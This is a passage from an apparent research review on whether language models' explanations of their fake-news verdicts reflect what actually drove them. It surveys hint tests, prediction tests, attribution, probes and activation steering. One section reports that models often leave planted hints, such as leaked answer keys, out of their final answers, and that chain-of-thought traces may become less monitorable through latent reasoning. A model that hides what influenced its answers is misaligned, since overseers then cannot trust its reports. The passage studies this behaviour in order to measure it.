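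A researcher could measure this error by collecting true stories from the same outlets, some from well before the end of the training data and some from after the model's release, and comparing how often the model calls each group fake. Stories from the months in between are best left out, because a model's knowledge can fade gradually. Claude Sonnet 4's answers, for instance, became worse in two steps almost two years apart.

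The next step would be to add today's date to the prompt. If that corrects many of the errors on recent stories, the model probably had the wrong date. If the errors are corrected only when a headline confirming the event is added, the model was missing information about the event. Neither problem can explain Lai's false positives, since the GossipCop articles come from a dataset published in 2020, long before the models Lai tested.

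### Changing a single fact

LiveFact has true and false versions of its claims, but they differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of changing a single fact. In one true claim, three Chinese astronauts were stuck on their space station after debris damaged their return capsule. The false claim about the same event cites a leaked bulletin, obtained by a Beijing newspaper, that supposedly reveals the crew had used more than 65% of its emergency oxygen. A model could reject the false claim because of its facts, its anonymous leak or its alarming tone.

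The same example casts some doubt on how Xu and colleagues interpret GPT-5.2's mistakes. Given evidence up to the day of the headline, the model called 83.2% of 1,390 false claims fake, 147 ambiguous and only three real, and gave no answer for 83. The researchers had labelled a claim as fake only when the evidence contradicted it, so they attributed these errors to excessive caution. But the models saw only the titles of web pages, and few titles would contradict a figure for oxygen use, so "ambiguous" may be the better answer for claims like that.

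Contrary evidence can reverse a verdict. In an example from Wang and colleagues, DelSA classified an article about the post office in Ebor as real after retrieving passages about other rural post offices. It then retrieved evidence that the Ebor office opened in 1868, closed in 1869 and reopened in 1910. The article placed the opening after the closure and reopening, and DelSA changed its verdict to "fake". However, several pieces of evidence changed at once, and the example comes from training, when the system received feedback based on the correct answers.

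To study explanations, a researcher could give a model several headlines and ask which one determined its verdict. The researcher would then delete that headline and ask for a new verdict, then also delete any other headline that supports the same conclusion and ask again.

The most direct evidence on whether explanations name an altered fact comes from Yao and colleagues. In their study, GPT-4o gave correct reasoning for most of its correct verdicts on stories with planted errors. It therefore often found a real error, but only rerunning the story with the error corrected could show that the error had determined the verdict.

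Of the experiments that changed the text or the evidence, only Lai's reports both coded reasons and the effect of an edit, but it does not match the two for each article.

| Signal | What the researchers changed | Effect found | Explanations compared with the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Lai: rewrote 50 true celebrity stories as hard news | No consistent change; GPT-5.2's errors rose from 11 to 16 | Only loosely: coded 85 errors, with no category for style |
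| Style | Wu and colleagues: rewrote fake news like CNN and real news like a tabloid | F1 fell by 3 to 38 points in 13 older detectors | No |
| Source | Loru and colleagues: gave the web address without the homepage | F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.78 (Gemini) and from 0.79 to 0.77 (GPT-4o mini) | No: analysed keywords for the full pages |
| Timeline | Wang and colleagues: put real events in a false order | Existing detectors scored 66% to 82%; always answering "real" would score 68% | No |
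| Timeline | Wallat and colleagues: removed the year from questions | 51% to 61% of correct answers stayed correct | No |
| Timeline and fact | Xu and colleagues: added evidence from the day of the event | GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 48% to 76% | No |
| Remembered names | Xu and colleagues: replaced real names with invented ones | Llama-3.1-8B changed 5% of verdicts, or 39% after training on the answers | No |

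## Other checks: planted hints, prediction tests and internal measurements

Few experiments on news verdicts edit the news item and check whether the effect on the verdict matches the reasons the model gave. Researchers have done this more often for other tasks, such as those using exam questions and patient records, and some have measured what happens inside the model instead. Most of these methods would work for news, though some of the results might not hold there.

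### Planted hints

In a hint test, a researcher asks a model the same question with and without a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the planted-hint design in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they planted cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions for reasoning models. By Young's account, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

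Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hints included a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier and an answer key described as leaked. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young's work on automatic coders showed that the choice of coder alone can change such rates by more than ten points, so these rates are not directly comparable with the 2025 rates.

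Which text the coder reads also matters. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the trace and the final answer separately for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

| Where keywords for the hint appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and final answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
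| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

None of gpt-oss-120b's 819 final answers contained a keyword, although 93.0% of its traces did. A news study that codes only the final explanation could therefore miss source signals that appear in the trace.

The true gap may be smaller, because keywords such as "source" and "pattern" can appear in a long trace for unrelated reasons. Keyword matches also can't show whether the model gave something as a reason or just mentioned it. In cases with the professor hint, the keyword search found a mention of the professor nearly 98% of the time, while a model that read the traces for an acknowledgement of the hint's influence found one 53.9% of the time.

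Traces may also become less informative over time. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several possible causes, including latent reasoning, which a model does not write out, and training in which the grader accidentally sees the trace. A coder therefore cannot conclude from a trace with no style signal that style played no part in the verdict.

Influences can also start in a model's reasoning trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting thoughts into models' traces, such as a resolution to avoid Lincoln. The inserted thoughts changed the outputs, but the models rarely disclosed extreme thoughts and only sometimes disclosed plausible ones.

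### When the verdict stays the same

A cue can change an explanation without changing the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models to choose the better of two summaries and explain the choice. In most of the experiments, the summaries were paraphrases of each other, so neither was better. The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by older software, swapped the labels, replaced them with an impressive-sounding but meaningless label, or hid them.

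When the researchers showed the judges swapped labels and then the correct ones, the judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. A stricter procedure, in which the judges first wrote notes with quotations and then scored the summaries from those notes alone, cut this to between 5% and 22%. Ties may explain much of the improvement, because a judge that has to pick a winner between two equally good summaries has little except the labels to go on. With the labels hidden, judges under the stricter procedure called 82% to 94% of the pairs equal, while the plain prompt produced almost no ties.

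The result for explanations is harder to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 1, explanations changed by about 0.75 to 0.81 when the labels changed and the verdict did not, which Tapwal and colleagues describe as substantial rewriting. Their formula is:

change = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of two texts and ranges from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). A change of 0.75 implies a similarity of −0.5, which would be very unusual for two explanations about the same pair of summaries. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, the plain judges' explanations changed by only 0.14 to 0.18. The higher figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold.

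The padding experiment is more clearly relevant to prompts that name signal categories. With the plain prompt, 30% to 55% of explanations echoed the padding, for instance by praising the longer summary's detail. The share was 48% to 70% when the prompt listed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency as criteria. Listing the criteria may have given the judges more ways to justify a preference for length.

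Even the number of reasons a model gives can change with an irrelevant detail. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models a decision, such as the rejection of a job applicant, and asked them only to explain it. When the applicant's name or another demographic detail changed, the number of distinct reasons changed by a median of two.

Veldanda reports these differences as statistically significant, but tested only whether their absolute size was above zero. An absolute difference cannot be negative, so almost any two names would pass. Comparing two names from the same demographic group would show how much explanations vary without a demographic difference. The result is one more reason for a tally of news signals to record whether a category appears rather than how many reasons it contains.

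### A hint test for news

An outlet's name would make a good planted cue. Suppose a model judges 500 articles real with no outlet named. When the researcher falsely attributes them to a notorious hoax site, 60 verdicts change to "fake". Attributing them instead to an invented outlet with a neutral name changes 20 verdicts.

If 15 of the 60 new explanations give the hoax site as a reason, the disclosure rate is 25%. But about 20 of the 60 verdicts might have changed with any outlet name. If all 15 disclosures come from the other 40, the rate among verdicts that the site's reputation changed is 37.5%. The researcher should also count how often explanations name the site when the verdict stays "real", because a model that always names the outlet would have a disclosure rate of 100%.

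Models may be more likely to mention an outlet than a leaked answer key in their final answers, since an outlet's reputation is legitimate evidence. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Young's keyword search found mentions of it in both the reasoning trace and the final answer in 58.8% of cases. When the hint was described as leaked or unauthorised, the search found mentions only in the trace in 62.7% of cases.

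### Predicting the next answer

Hint tests only work when models follow the hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that models do this less often as they improve, which leaves fewer cases to study. It proposes scoring an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next.

A second model, the predictor, sees a question, the first model's answer, and a slightly different question. It predicts the first model's answer to the new question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

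normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, or one third. This is a net figure, so the explanations might have corrected 15 predictions in 100 and made five correct ones wrong.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions gave a short profile of a person and asked for a prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will leave. Averaged over five predictors, every model's explanations helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best models' explanations fixed about a third of the wrong predictions.

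To check whether any sensible explanation would help the predictor, just because it contains information about heart disease, the researchers also tried explanations from other models that had given the same answer. These helped less, even when the other model was stronger. The explanations must therefore contain information specific to the model that wrote them, which is the best evidence so far that stated reasons have some connection to a model's decisions.

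Explanations can also mislead. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, a dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve. A coder would have recorded the principle as the stated reason for the first answer, even though the model did not follow it in the second.

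### The dispute over self-explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that models can report their own reasons at all. They argue that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer and writes an explanation the same way it writes anything else, so they consider genuine introspection unlikely. They also argue that the usual tests can't determine whether models report their real reasons, partly because those tests rely on the assumption that a model which decides similarly on similar inputs must have reasoned similarly. Deleting a comma can change a model's answer, so it is hard to say which inputs count as similar.

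They mention prediction tests only in a footnote, where they set them aside as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. This leaves the strongest opposing evidence largely unanswered. Some of their objections apply to that evidence. For example, the researchers collected only one answer per question from each model, so some answers may have been flukes. But random flukes make answers harder to predict with or without an explanation, so they would tend to hide a gain from the explanation rather than create one.

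A model's explanations can help people predict its behaviour even if the model does not introspect. Suppose a model has learned from training that chest pain is an important sign of heart disease. That association could shape both its diagnoses and its explanations without the model inspecting how it reached a particular diagnosis. Its explanations would then help predict its behaviour in general, but could still be wrong about individual cases. Such explanations could therefore teach someone what a fake-news detector tends to rely on, but would not be enough for someone appealing against the removal of a particular post.

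A prediction test for news would show the predictor an article, the verdict and an edited version of the article. Most small edits leave the verdict unchanged. If 12% of edits change it, a predictor that always answers "no change" is right 88% of the time, and explanations can add at most 12 percentage points. Choosing the edits so that half of them change the verdict leaves more room to measure how much explanations help.

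### Token attribution

All the tests so far treat the model as a closed box. Token attribution instead gives each token, a word or part of a word, a score for its effect on the output. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes two common methods. Occlusion masks or replaces a token and measures the change in the log-probability of the answer. If masking "SHOCKING" in the tap-water headline lowers the probability of "fake" from 90% to 60%, the word's score is:

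ln(0.90) − ln(0.60) ≈ 0.41

The other method multiplies the token's numerical representation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when that representation changes slightly. Unlike occlusion, which needs only the output probabilities, this method requires access to the model's internals.

A researcher could add up the scores of the words that coders mark as sensational and compare the total with how often explanations name style. Source signals are harder to measure this way because a missing citation has no token to score. The total also depends on the scoring method. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of toxic comments, compared Shapley values, which average a word's contribution over many combinations of words, with integrated gradients, which add up gradients between a blank input and the real one. Integrated gradients spread the credit more widely across the comment,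 so no single word stood out as the main cause.

In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 sort news items into four topics and explain its choices. A simpler model, a linear classifier, identified the words that pointed towards or away from each topic. Explanations of correct answers mentioned more of the supporting words, and explanations of wrong answers mentioned more of the contradicting ones.

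This may be weak evidence about DeepSeek-R1's reasons. Patil scored the words by how they counted for or against the classifier's chosen topic, even when DeepSeek-R1 chose a different one. In those cases, words that counted against the classifier's topic would often favour DeepSeek-R1's, so any explanation of DeepSeek-R1's choice would naturally cite them. Removing the supporting words also had little effect on DeepSeek-R1, whose accuracy was 84.8% without them and 85.4% when Patil removed random words instead.

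### Probes

As a model processes a text, each of its layers computes a set of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that probes on the early to middle layers can separate true statements from false ones, even when the model goes on to give a wrong answer. For a news detector, a researcher could train one probe on matched sober and sensational articles and another on articles with real and invented sources, then check what each probe detects when the model gives its verdict.

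Researchers dispute what truth probes detect. A common score, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on. But a probe trained on one kind of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Probes trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them.

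Style is a particular problem for probes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Kumar in which a change of style alone reduced probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance. Training on varied styles restored near-perfect detection. A truth probe trained on plain sentences could therefore fail on a tabloid story, whether or not the model has the relevant facts. Results also depend on where in the text the researcher reads the activations. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), moving a probe from the end of a statement to the marker that ends the speaker's turn raised one score from 0.628 to 0.900.

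A probe may also measure something other than truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that a probe could be tracking coherence or likelihood. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling knowledge, because some false answers arise through almost the same internal steps as correct ones. This problem would matter most for mixed-truth articles, where the false details often concern people and places the model has learned a lot about.

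Even a reliable probe shows only that information is present in a model. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes six ways to tell from a model's internals whether a name is real or invented, and notes that none of them shows whether the distinction affects what the model does. Even if a probe finds that the Nordic Institute for Sleep Hydrology is unfamiliar to the model, the verdict could still depend on the headline.

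### Changing the activations

Researchers test whether a signal affects the output by changing the model's activations. *Patching* copies activations from one input into the model's processing of another. *Steering* adds or subtracts an activation pattern associated with a feature, such as a sensational tone.

Liao and Cao (2026) used both methods in *Brand-as-Memory* to study how models that read images respond to a news outlet's name. They made screenshots of six neutral articles, changed only the masthead, and asked "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average log-odds of "yes" against "no" were +6.32 for *The New York Times* and −4.59 for the *National Enquirer*, equivalent to probabilities of about 99.8% and 1%.

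Their first probe separated high-credibility from low-credibility outlets perfectly at every layer, including the first. It had probably just learned to recognise the names, since a similar probe could also learn arbitrary labels for the outlets better than chance. Patching gave a clearer answer. Liao and Cao transferred activations from a screenshot with one masthead (the donor) to the same article with another (the recipient), and calculated:

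transfer = (patched score − recipient's score) / (donor's score − recipient's score)

Transfer ranges from 0, where the patched layer made no difference, to 1, where it carried the whole effect of the outlet's name. It was near zero through roughly the first 60% of the layers, rose to 0.37 at layer 19 of 28, and levelled off in the late layers. The outlet's name is therefore readable from the first layers but affects the answer through the later ones.

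Liao and Cao also wrote two versions of each article, one with named attributions and public records, the other with anonymous sources and sensational framing. The outlet's reputation had about 1.8 times as much effect as this difference in content. The anonymously sourced version still scored +1.58 when attributed to a reputable outlet, and the version with named sources scored −1.00 when attributed to a disreputable one. Steering against the credibility pattern reduced the gap between outlets by 41%, while telling the model to judge the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced it by 89%.

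Liao and Cao's conclusion that such models trust a newspaper's name over the evidence is too strong, because they asked about the source. Someone who reads a badly written article in *The New York Times* can reasonably answer that the newspaper is credible and still doubt the article. The experiment needs repeating with models asked whether the article is real or fake, and asked for their reasons, which Liao and Cao did not collect.

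Their other comparisons suggest splitting the codebook's source category into the publishing outlet and the sources cited inside the article. The outlet's name mattered more than the content in five of the seven models they tested, but an authority cited within the article had at most 16% as much effect as the content in any of them. A tally with a single source category would count both as source signals. With separate categories, researchers could check whether the models' explanations make the same distinction.

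Steering can also change a fact-checker's verdicts. In *REFLEX*, Kong, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B to judge claims and explain its verdicts, then steered it with patterns derived from 465 examples. On one collection, its macro F1 rose from 60.59 to 64.99 out of 100, and ChatGPT rated its explanations slightly less misleading. Kong and colleagues describe the method as separating fact from style, by which they mean the style of the explanation, not of the news. They inferred the patterns for fact and style from examples where training had changed the verdict from wrong to right or from right to wrong, so the improvement does not show that the steered model's explanations give the actual reasons for its verdicts.

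To test by steering whether a detector relies on style, a researcher would first compute the average difference in activations between sensational and sober versions of the same articles. The researcher would then subtract that pattern while the model judges new articles, and check whether verdicts change more often when the explanation named style. This test needs a placebo too, such as an unrelated pattern of the same strength, because any large enough change to the activations can disrupt a model. *SteerCheck* (2026), an audit of steering methods, reports failed checks and effects that varied between models, so a result from one detector may not apply to another.

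### What carries over to news verdicts

The gap between traces and final answers probably exists for news as well, since models write both in the same way whatever the task. The size of the gap is less likely to be the same. The hint tests used exam questions with one correct option and cues that did not belong in the reasoning, while a news prompt that asks for reasons gives the model an obvious opportunity to mention the outlet.

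The gains in prediction are a less certain guide to fake-news verdicts. An explanation can cover most of a patient profile, which has about ten features stated in a sentence or two. A news article has hundreds of details, and the model may also remember the story. An explanation that cites the missing institute might help a predictor when an edit changes the institute, but not when it changes the date.

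Liao and Cao's experiment is the closest to news, and its finding that an outlet's name affects the output may well hold for verdicts on articles. The ratio of 1.8 should not carry over, because asking whether an article is true makes its content more relevant to the answer. Probe scores transfer least well, since a new model needs a new probe and even a change in writing style can make an existing one fail.
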